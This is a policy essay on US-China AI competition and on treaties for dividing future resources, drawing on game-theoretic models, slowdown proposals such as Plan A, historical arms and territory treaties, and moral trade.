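| Accelerate (c = 25) | 51 | 35 |

With a danger of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, so each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. With a danger of 25, they face a coordination game, much like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Each country would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, and accelerate if it did not.

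In the model, a country should hold back if its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds the temptation divided by the danger. With these numbers, the threshold is 16/25, or 64%. If the danger were 100 instead of 25, the threshold would be 16%. Scientific evidence that convinces both governments the danger is greater could therefore make restraint more likely, as better inspections could.

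Benefit-sharing helps by reducing the prize for coming first. If the winner had to give 20 of its 100 units to the loser, first place would be worth 80 and second place 40. The temptation would fall from 16 to 8, and a danger of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Neither country would lose on average, because each is equally likely to give or receive. But the winner would still have to keep its promise to share.

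Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If each threatens to accelerate permanently after a breach, both can keep holding back, provided that AGI is unlikely in any one round and that they earn more before it arrives by both holding back than by both accelerating. The second condition is doubtful, since companies that develop products faster usually earn more. Where the temptation exceeds the danger, restraint also becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because the earnings before AGI arrives matter less.

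The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which may not be true. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy (Chan 2026). If so, coming first is worth less to Beijing than to Washington, and Beijing may be easier to persuade to accept restraint. The repeated version of the model also leaves out delay, since acceleration changes who wins and how dangerous the result is but not when AGI arrives.

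Holding back spares both countries the cost c, so this gain, unlike the gain from dividing the future, doesn't depend on risk aversion or on uncertainty about who will win. Even a country certain to win would prefer 100 to 100 − c, as long as it could slow down without losing its lead.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group, which earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in disaster. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it wanted several companies in several countries to develop AI slowly and safely under a "verified slowdown".

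In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the slowdown begins when both countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs while negotiations continue. Kokotajlo explained the rest of the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2026). Governments would forbid the rapid intelligence explosion that automated AI research might cause. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but conversations with customers would stay private. With the research public and nobody racing ahead, other companies and countries would catch up.

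Kokotajlo warned that the world would keep building computers during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. Each side could have a kill switch for the other's new sites, or the sites could be in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without bloodshed or starting a world war.

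Life under this slowdown would still change very quickly. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pause. A cap on computing power would limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". They reject a complete and permanent pause because they expect it to collapse within years or decades, and think the chance of somebody secretly building superintelligence would grow the longer it lasted.

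The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%, though he considers every alternative worse.

Friedman thinks the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. Two governments that fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about who should be ahead after they avoid it. Under the plan, China would get access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. The terms that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

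### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that finding out might take decades. Under their draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later, and lead a coalition that aimed to include every country.

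The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI. Because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of calculations, the treaty also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes inspection harder. Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and relies on publishing research.

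A smaller agreement would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the treaty, members would therefore use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside, and as a last resort would disrupt their projects.

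Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI and hurting industry and investors. Inspections could leak secrets, and the treaty's powers could help authoritarians, though in their view less than the current race does. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. Their argument depends on how likely disaster is. A government that believes there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, the figure they use, has good reason to accept these drawbacks, but one that considers the danger remote would see the treaty mainly as the loss of a lead.

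### Would a slowdown keep a division possible?

A slowdown would probably give the two powers longer to agree on how to divide future resources, because it would make a sudden victory for either side less likely.

Plan A might also make the odds more even, because publishing all AI research should help the side that is behind catch up by copying what it reads. In Moorhouse's model, more even odds would enlarge the surplus from a division. Hirshleifer's warning about information suggests that publication could ruin a bargain by revealing who is going to win, but this seems less likely if the other side can catch up.

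Washington would then have less to bargain with. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the United States would receive 5,789 units at 80% odds but only 5,000 at even odds. It would do better to agree on the shares before the slowdown, or as part of the same deal. A guaranteed larger share could compensate it for letting China catch up, the concession Friedman expects it to refuse. But combining the two agreements would delay the slowdown until a much harder negotiation was finished. If the danger is as great as Kokotajlo and Scher believe, that delay could do more harm than losing the 789 units.

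A failed slowdown could leave less time than no slowdown at all. If both sides had spent five years building data centres during the slowdown, either could break the agreement and advance much faster than before. Destroying the new machines would limit this danger, but researchers would keep what they had learned about algorithms.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The governments' own talks have been much narrower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, Biden and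 Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments. But the summit in Washington that September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Besides the incident channel, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

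Experts interviewed by VOA expected the incident channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

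In separate talks, a new US-China military working group on preventing and managing crises met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI that goes further than China's account. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The US government has not explained whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has described how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult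 even with clear rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* identifies severe political obstacles to regulating AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

Stafford and Trager's bargain would require the United States to share technology in return for restraint. The United States is currently withholding technology, and China has promised no restraint in developing AI. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The most powerful chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said few Chinese orders were coming in, according to The Straits Times.

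None of these measures comes close to sharing power. The two governments have not limited how large a model either may train, offered the other a share of future gains, or agreed to let anyone inspect a data centre. A hotline and a rule about human involvement could prevent a dangerous accident, but they would not change the race. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails". In the same press conference, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

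Trump and Xi have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the US–China relationship allows.

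## Treaties signed before the stakes were known

In December 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty before anyone had properly surveyed the continent's resources. The case for early AI agreements predicts bargains like this one, because none of the signatories could tell what it was giving up. The historical record partly supports that prediction, but it also suggests that several other conditions have to hold.

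### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan named the idea the "veil of uncertainty" in 1985. People behind this veil know who they are, unlike Rawls's parties, but cannot predict how a general rule will affect them over many years. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might accept a rule against all price supports, because he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose overall. The more general and lasting a rule is, the harder its effects are to predict, so negotiators can increase the uncertainty by writing broader, longer-lasting rules.

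The political scientist Oran Young brought this idea into the study of treaties. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states agree on rules for some shared problems but not for others that look similar, and proposed a model of "institutional bargaining" to explain it. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) summarises the model as one in which states seek consensus without knowing exactly what gains are available, so they spend part of their time looking for joint gains instead of only dividing them. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young attributes this "veil of uncertainty" to anything that makes it hard to foresee how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time.

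Economists who study environmental treaties have modelled the idea. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) builds on a 1998 result by Na and Shin about three countries that can each cut pollution. Suppose every unit of cuts, wherever it happens, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and that making y units of cuts costs a country y²/2. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff.

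| Value of each unit of cuts | All three sign | This country stays out, the others sign | Nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Average | 18 | 17 | 9.7 |

If the countries know their own values before they decide, the first stays out, because it would get 10.5 outside the treaty and nothing inside it. The other two then don't sign either, because the second would get 9.5 from a two-country treaty and 10 with no treaty. If they have to decide before they know their values, each would get an average of 18 by signing and 17 by staying out, so all three sign.

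The treaty works because ignorance gives all the governments the same interests. They are neutral about risk, so they have no need for the insurance that the two powers seek in Moorhouse's model. Shared ignorance is therefore a second reason to negotiate early, but it has two weaknesses. Once the first country learns its value, it will wish it had stayed out, so the treaty survives only if membership is binding. Payments between countries could also replace the veil. The third country gains 13.5 from full membership and could pay the first country the 10.5 it needs, even after everyone knows the values. Finus and Pintassilgo propose such transfers and find that differences between countries can then become an advantage. They also qualify the veil's benefit for cases where countries are unsure how large the total gain is, rather than who will receive it.

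Brennan and Buchanan's argument for lasting rules also conflicts with what governments do. Barbara Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found, in a random sample of international agreements, that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they face more uncertainty or are more averse to risk. A longer duration might make a treaty's effects harder to predict, but a risk-averse government may respond by agreeing only to a short treaty or by refusing to sign.

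### Antarctica

Seven of the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty had claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. Under Article IV, no party gives up its claim, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its position. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the parties with voting rights send inspectors anywhere in Antarctica at any time.

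The Antarctic Treaty doesn't mention mining. Forethought's essay on early agreements points out that the signatories included a review after 30 years partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that this arguably made the treaty possible. Since 1991, any voting party has been able to call a conference to amend the treaty, but none has. If amendments from such a conference don't take effect within two years, any party can give notice and leave two years later.

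Minerals became an issue sooner. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the parties spent most of the following decade writing rules for mining and finished a convention in 1988. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed on the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining altogether. From 2048, any voting party can ask for a review of the ban. *The Evolving Geopolitics of Polar Regions* credits the treaty system with damping competition over Antarctica but describes some uncertainty after mid-century.

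Better information has therefore not ended this agreement, although nobody has yet found a deposit worth the cost of extracting through the ice. The agreement also took a long time to reach. Levy and colleagues list Antarctica among the issues that took two decades or more to settle after reaching the international agenda.

A treaty that froze American and Chinese claims to future resources would postpone a dispute, as the Antarctic Treaty did. But Antarctic claims don't change while diplomats wait. If the United States and China froze their claims and kept racing to develop AI, one of them might be able to take everything by the time the treaty was reviewed.

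### The deep seabed

In the 1960s, geologists and mining companies became excited about nodules of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the floor of the Pacific. Negotiators worked on a new law of the sea from 1973 to 1982. Part XI of their convention declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage it. A company wanting to mine would have to survey two sites of equal estimated value and give one to the Authority, which could mine it through its own company, the Enterprise, or reserve it for developing countries. The convention also capped production and could require miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise.

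The value of the nodules was unknown, but it was clear which countries had the technology to collect them. The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and a review process that could impose amendments on countries without their consent. This fits the distinction Finus and Pintassilgo draw, because countries were less certain about the total benefits than about how they would be shared. The United States could see that it would be making sacrifices for other countries' benefit.

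By 1994, metal prices were lower than miners had hoped, and most industrial countries still hadn't joined the convention. A new agreement that year dropped the production limits and the compulsory technology sales, and relieved governments of the duty to fund the Enterprise's first mine. It also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's council to the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force, so the United States would get the seat as soon as it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified. The American government signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

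That compromise was easy to accept because the nodules had little value. The dispute resumed as demand for battery metals grew. In 2021, the island state of Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, and the Authority missed the deadline. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. China and the head of the Authority said that mining without the Authority's approval would break international law. In January 2026, the American ocean agency changed its rules so that a company can apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

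Nearly every country joined the agreement, but it did not bind the one most able to act alone. Mining in breach of it is easy to detect because mining ships are large and slow, but nobody has a good way to punish it. An agreement to divide AI wealth would have the same weakness if it left out one of the two leading powers, and far more would be at stake.

### Outer space and the Moon

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, when both had programmes to put people on the Moon and neither could be sure of getting there first. Their situation is probably the closest historical match for that of Moorhouse's two powers. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon, by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Each power gave up the chance to own the Moon in return for the other doing the same.

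The United States and the Soviet Union agreed quickly on the Outer Space Treaty. Both submitted drafts in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the final text that December. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Military planners could give these up easily because missiles on the ground did the same job more cheaply. The treaty also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and it opens bases on the Moon to visitors from other parties on a reciprocal basis.

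Because the Outer Space Treaty was agreed quickly, parts of it are vague. Article II bars countries from owning the Moon but leaves unclear whether a company can own the ore it digs up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle this. It called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining was about to become feasible. By then the Americans had landed six times, and people could guess who would mine first. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined, and the agreement has had only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in 2024. It is close to what Levy and colleagues call a "dead letter" regime, which has explicit rules that hardly anyone expects others to follow.

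National governments filled the gap. A 2015 American law gives citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. More than 50 countries had signed them by the end of 2025, but China and Russia, which are planning their own lunar base, had not.

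The 1967 treaty has survived, but the most capable countries have interpreted its vague part in their own favour. This is roughly what Brennan and Buchanan would expect. The two powers accepted a general rule when neither knew who would benefit, and refused a specific one twelve years later, when they had a much better idea of who would. But the comparison is imperfect because the Moon Agreement also required more, since a country that could one day mine the Moon would have had to share the proceeds.

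### Fixed ratios of warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resembles a division of power more closely than the other three, because it directly fixed the relative strength of its members. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. With a few exceptions, the five countries stopped building such ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for either side to launch a surprise attack across the ocean.

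The delegates had a good idea of how their countries would fare without a treaty. The ratios followed existing strength, and all the delegates knew that the American economy could outbuild Japan's. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage because an unlimited race would have left Japan with less. American codebreakers also read the Japanese government's telegrams during the conference and learned that Japan would settle for 60% while it was still asking for 70%. In terms of Moorhouse's model, the Americans knew the least Japan would accept and took most of the surplus.

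When the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, nobody knew which ships would matter. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty in 1930. The 1922 treaty also let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and one of Japan's conversions, the *Akagi*, led the attack on Pearl Harbor. Two countries that fixed the ratio of their AI chips could similarly end up competing in algorithms or robotics instead.

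The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships are hard to hide, so major cheating would have been visible, but Japan built several cruisers well over the permitted weight, and the other navies could not be sure of it. Any member could end the treaty in 1936 by giving two years' notice. Officers who considered the ratio a humiliation had gained control of Japan's navy, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its designers had already begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the treaty's maximum size.

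Leaving the treaty made Japan worse off. In 1940, Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet, and Japan had no hope of maintaining even the three-fifths ratio. Katō's calculation was still right, but the people who now ran the navy cared more about equal status. A government's attitude to risk, on which the whole surplus in Moorhouse's model depends, can change within a dozen years.

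Some agreements are more durable. Levy and colleagues found that several arrangements between East and West, including those on nuclear proliferation, Berlin and pollution in the Baltic, survived as relations worsened between 1979 and 1984. Once governments have built an agreement, keeping it takes less effort than replacing it. But Levy and colleagues also note that Nazi Germany abandoned almost all of the previous government's commitments, and that scholars know far less about how agreements decay than about why they last.

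### The negotiations that failed

| | Could the parties tell who would gain? | Value at signing | Could others see a breach? | Could one breach be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Hardly | Low | Yes | No |
| Outer space, 1967 | Hardly | Low | Mostly | No |
| Deep seabed, 1982 | Largely | Low, with high hopes | Yes | No |
| Warships, 1922 | Largely | High | Yes for battleships, less so for tonnage | No |
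| A division of AI-era resources | Partly | Possibly almost everything | Partly | Perhaps |

The last column is the most worrying. In all four historical cases, a country that discovered cheating would have had years to respond. A battleship took about three years to build, and a secret mine in Antarctica would not have enabled a country to conquer others. The treaties also had few decisive parties, except for the seabed convention, the only one a major power refused. A division between the United States and China would at least have the advantage of few decisive parties.

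It's hard to know how much uncertainty helped governments reach these agreements. Governments were most uncertain about what they stood to gain or lose in Antarctica and outer space, but little was immediately at stake in either, so those treaties might have succeeded simply because they required governments to give up little. Looking only at signed treaties also leaves out the bargains that governments never made.

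The Arctic is a useful comparison because the same two superpowers faced each other there in similar polar conditions. In a 1989 lecture, *The Arctic in World Affairs*, Young noted that the region produced over 20% of American crude oil and over 60% of Soviet oil and gas, and that submarines carrying nuclear missiles could hide there extremely well. He thought this made it harder to demilitarise the Arctic as the Antarctic Treaty had demilitarised Antarctica. Antarctica also had a close community of scientists, strengthened by the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. The Arctic had nothing comparable, partly because military and economic interests came first. The Arctic countries did agree on narrower matters such as polar bears and fur seals.

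A failed agreement that more closely parallels AI came in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the plan. The value of atomic energy and the length of the American monopoly were both very uncertain, but this didn't help the two sides agree, because both governments thought a breach could be decisive and neither would make itself vulnerable first.

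Uncertainty seems to help negotiations when a breach would be slow and survivable, but much less otherwise. A better test would compare negotiations with similar stakes but different amounts of uncertainty, including some that failed.

### A treaty on space resources

If early treaties succeed when little is at stake, ownership of resources in space is a natural subject for one now. Space mining has almost no effect on any government's budget today, but it could matter enormously to a much larger economy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, matching the fastest economic growth that Plan A would allow, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 13 years. The heat would become a problem long before then. An economy that kept growing would have to collect energy in space, where the Sun's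 total output is about two billion times what the Earth receives.

Forethought imagines the United States committing to defend and administer some stars and giving every American citizen an equal, tradeable claim to them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty appears to forbid this, because administering stars for one country's citizens looks very much like national appropriation. However, any party can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

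Most proposals so far concern mining on the Moon and asteroids. In 2019, a working group of governments, companies and academics in The Hague suggested that operators should get priority rights to a site for a limited time and area. It also suggested that countries should share benefits through means such as training and access to data, with no compulsory payments. A UN working group is due to finish recommended principles on space resources in 2027. The Moon Agreement would share the proceeds more equitably but leaves the formula to be agreed later. Another precedent is a satellite communications plan adopted in 1988, which reserves an orbital position for every country, including those that can't yet launch anything.

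Even a small reservation of that kind could be valuable. In Moorhouse's model, racing at even odds is worth only 100 units to each power because the loser ends up with 1. If a treaty reserved a hundredth of the 10,000 units for the loser, each power would have an even chance of getting 9,900 or 100. That is worth about 995 units, almost ten times as much. Reserving a tenth would raise the figure to 3,000.

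A small reserve also gives the winner little reason to break the treaty. If a failed breach would ruin the winner, and it already holds 99%, it would need to be about 99.9% sure of success before a breach was worthwhile, compared with 92.5% under an even split. The risk of failure wouldn't deter a winner that is certain of success, but honouring the treaty would cost it only 1% of its wealth, so even a weak attachment to its promises or its reputation at home might be enough to make it comply. Reserving another 1% for countries outside both camps would cost it about as little.

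A more ambitious treaty could follow the Antarctic model and ban permanent claims beyond, say, the Moon and the nearer asteroids until a review conference. Breaches would be fairly visible at first, because telescopes and tracking stations can detect launches. They would become harder to detect and reverse once factories in space could build more factories. The ban would need to end, or be replaced by a division of territory, before then. Negotiators would therefore do better to tie the review to industrial capability than to a date.

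The treaty would need the United States and China at the start, and probably Russia, India, Japan and the European space powers soon afterwards. The Moon Agreement shows how little a treaty achieves if the countries that can reach the resources stay out. The United States would be harder to persuade than China. American companies launch most of the world's spacecraft, and a 2020 executive order rejects both the Moon Agreement and the view of space as a global commons. An equal division would require the United States to give up a visible lead, much as Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention did in 1982. It would give up far less by promising the loser a hundredth of resources that nobody can yet collect, and China, which trails in launches, would have good reason to accept.

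## Deals that move resources to where a party values them most

A treaty could promise China 1% of the resources in space, but nobody knows whether that share would be worth a fortune or almost nothing. People who agree about who owns what can still trade on this uncertainty. Beth and Bill's agreement about space resources was a material-stakes deal, a trade that depends on a factual outcome. Farmers make a similar trade when they sell next summer's wheat at a fixed price. A farmer who earns too little at harvest could lose the farm, while the speculator who buys the wheat can absorb a bad year's losses and expects to profit on average.

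### Insurance against a small future

In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse imagines that Annie and Bob will each have 100 units of resources if the total is large and 10 if it is small. Both outcomes are equally likely. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob values resources by their logarithm. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and that she will give him 8 if it is small.

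| | Large total | Small total | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

On average, Bob gives up 11 units to Annie. He still prefers the deal because having 18 units instead of 10 in the small case matters more to him than having 100 instead of 70 in the large one.

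Other terms would work too. If Annie gave Bob all 10 of her units in the small case, he would pay up to 50 in the large case, and she would accept anything above 10. But she could not protect him completely, since they have only 20 units between them when the total is small. An ordinary insurer can pay for one burnt house because most of its customers' houses are still standing, but a disappointing future would hit the insurer as hard as everyone else.

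Annie's side of the deal suits people who can always use more resources. A philanthropist who wants to create as many happy lives as possible can use a thousandth galaxy as well as the first, but someone who wants a comfortable life cannot. Moorhouse thinks such deals could be good for the world because they would give people with impartial aims more resources on average. However, they would equally favour someone who wanted to fill galaxies with copies of himself.

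### When the same resources do more good

Two people with the same attitude to risk can also gain from a trade if one of them has moral reasons to want resources more in a particular outcome. Moorhouse gives the example of Clara, who cares more than David about having resources if it turns out that resources can relieve a great deal of wild animal suffering. They could agree that David pays Clara in that case and Clara pays David otherwise.

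He works through the numbers with another pair, Ava and Ben, who each have 50 units whatever happens. There is a 10% chance that every unit can do 100 times as much good as usual. (In his version, this depends on whether a particular moral view is correct, which raises the separate problem of who decides. The arithmetic would be the same for a factual question.) Ava cares only about how much good she does, so her expected impact is

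0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545

Ben values a unit equally in either case. He therefore sells Ava all 50 of his high-stakes units in return for 6 of her low-stakes ones. The low-stakes case is nine times as likely, so a fair price would be 50/9, or about 5.6 units, and Ben makes a small profit. The number of units he can expect to have rises from 50 to 50.4. Ava now has 100 units in the high-stakes case and 44 in the other, and her expected impact is

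0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6

### The ceiling on the gains

Ava has nearly doubled her impact. She began with half of the high-stakes units and now has all of them, so trading with Ben could at most double her impact, even if each unit did a million times as much good as usual.

She could do better in a large market with many people like Ben. She would sell all 50 of her low-stakes units and, at fair odds, buy 450 high-stakes units, giving her 500 in total. Her expected impact would be 5,000, or 9.2 times what it was without trade.

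To find the general limit, let q be the probability of the high-stakes case and m the amount by which it multiplies the good that each unit does. Somebody with w units in each case has an expected impact of w(qm + 1 − q). If she sells everything she has in the low-stakes case at fair odds, her holdings in the high-stakes case rise from w to w/q. Her expected impact is then q × m × w/q, which equals wm. Dividing this by the original impact gives

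Gain = m / (qm + 1 − q)

As m grows, the 1 − q in the denominator becomes negligible, and the gain approaches 1/q. If the high-stakes case has a 10% chance, a party can increase its expected impact at most tenfold, even if resources would do 10^100 times as much good in that case.

| Chance of high stakes (q) | Multiplier (m) | Gain from one equally rich partner | Gain in a large market |
|---|---|---|---|
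| 0.5 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.47 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.91 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 2.00 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.50 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 2.00 | 100 |

These figures assume the sellers accept fair odds. If Ben valued resources by their logarithm, he would never sell his last unit, because having nothing would be infinitely bad for him. But he would sell 49 of his 50 high-stakes units for just over 27 of Ava's low-stakes ones, and her expected impact would still reach about 1,010.

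Great powers have limited room to gain from these deals because they already own so much. A party with a share s of all resources can multiply its holdings by at most 1/s, since it cannot buy more than everything. Two superpowers that had divided the future equally could each at most double their impact, and one that had settled for 20% could increase it fivefold. In Moorhouse's model, an even split is worth 50 times as much to each side as racing at even odds. That figure measures resources rather than moral impact, but it suggests that diplomats should settle the division before negotiating these deals.

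Even doubling seems unrealistic for superpowers, because the buyer would have to own everything in the high-stakes case, leaving the seller unable to defend itself. If the seller kept a third of all resources for its own safety, the buyer could only go from a half to two-thirds, a gain of at most one third.

### Moral trade without uncertainty

Some trades between people with different values can wait. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Both think the bargain makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

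Victoria and Paul's bargain doesn't depend on uncertainty, unlike Ava and Ben's, which they have to make before they know which case they are in. Victoria and Paul could make the same bargain next year with full knowledge of farming and foreign aid, and they would lose only a year of its benefits by waiting. Two great powers could likewise trade over their values after transformative AI arrives, as long as each still had something the other wanted.

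People can also create uncertainty when it would help them. In another of Ord's examples, two people would achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. Governments could likewise use a lottery to choose between their projects when neither would concede to the other.

Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria must believe that Paul is really avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the agreement. Ava has less to fear on the second point, since Ben was unlikely to give her his 50 units without a deal. But she has to rely on him to pay after the whole economy has been transformed. Ben also has reason to worry. Ord notes that under most moral theories concerned only with outcomes, people should break an unenforceable deal if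 doing so wouldn't harm their reputation. In the low-stakes case, Ava might decide that the 6 units she owes Ben would do more good if she kept them.

### Hedging without a partner

A foundation can move money to the futures where it will need it most without finding another party to make a deal with. Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, modelled a strategy she called mission hedging, in which a charity invests in the firms it opposes. For example, an anti-smoking foundation might buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more money when there are more smokers to help.

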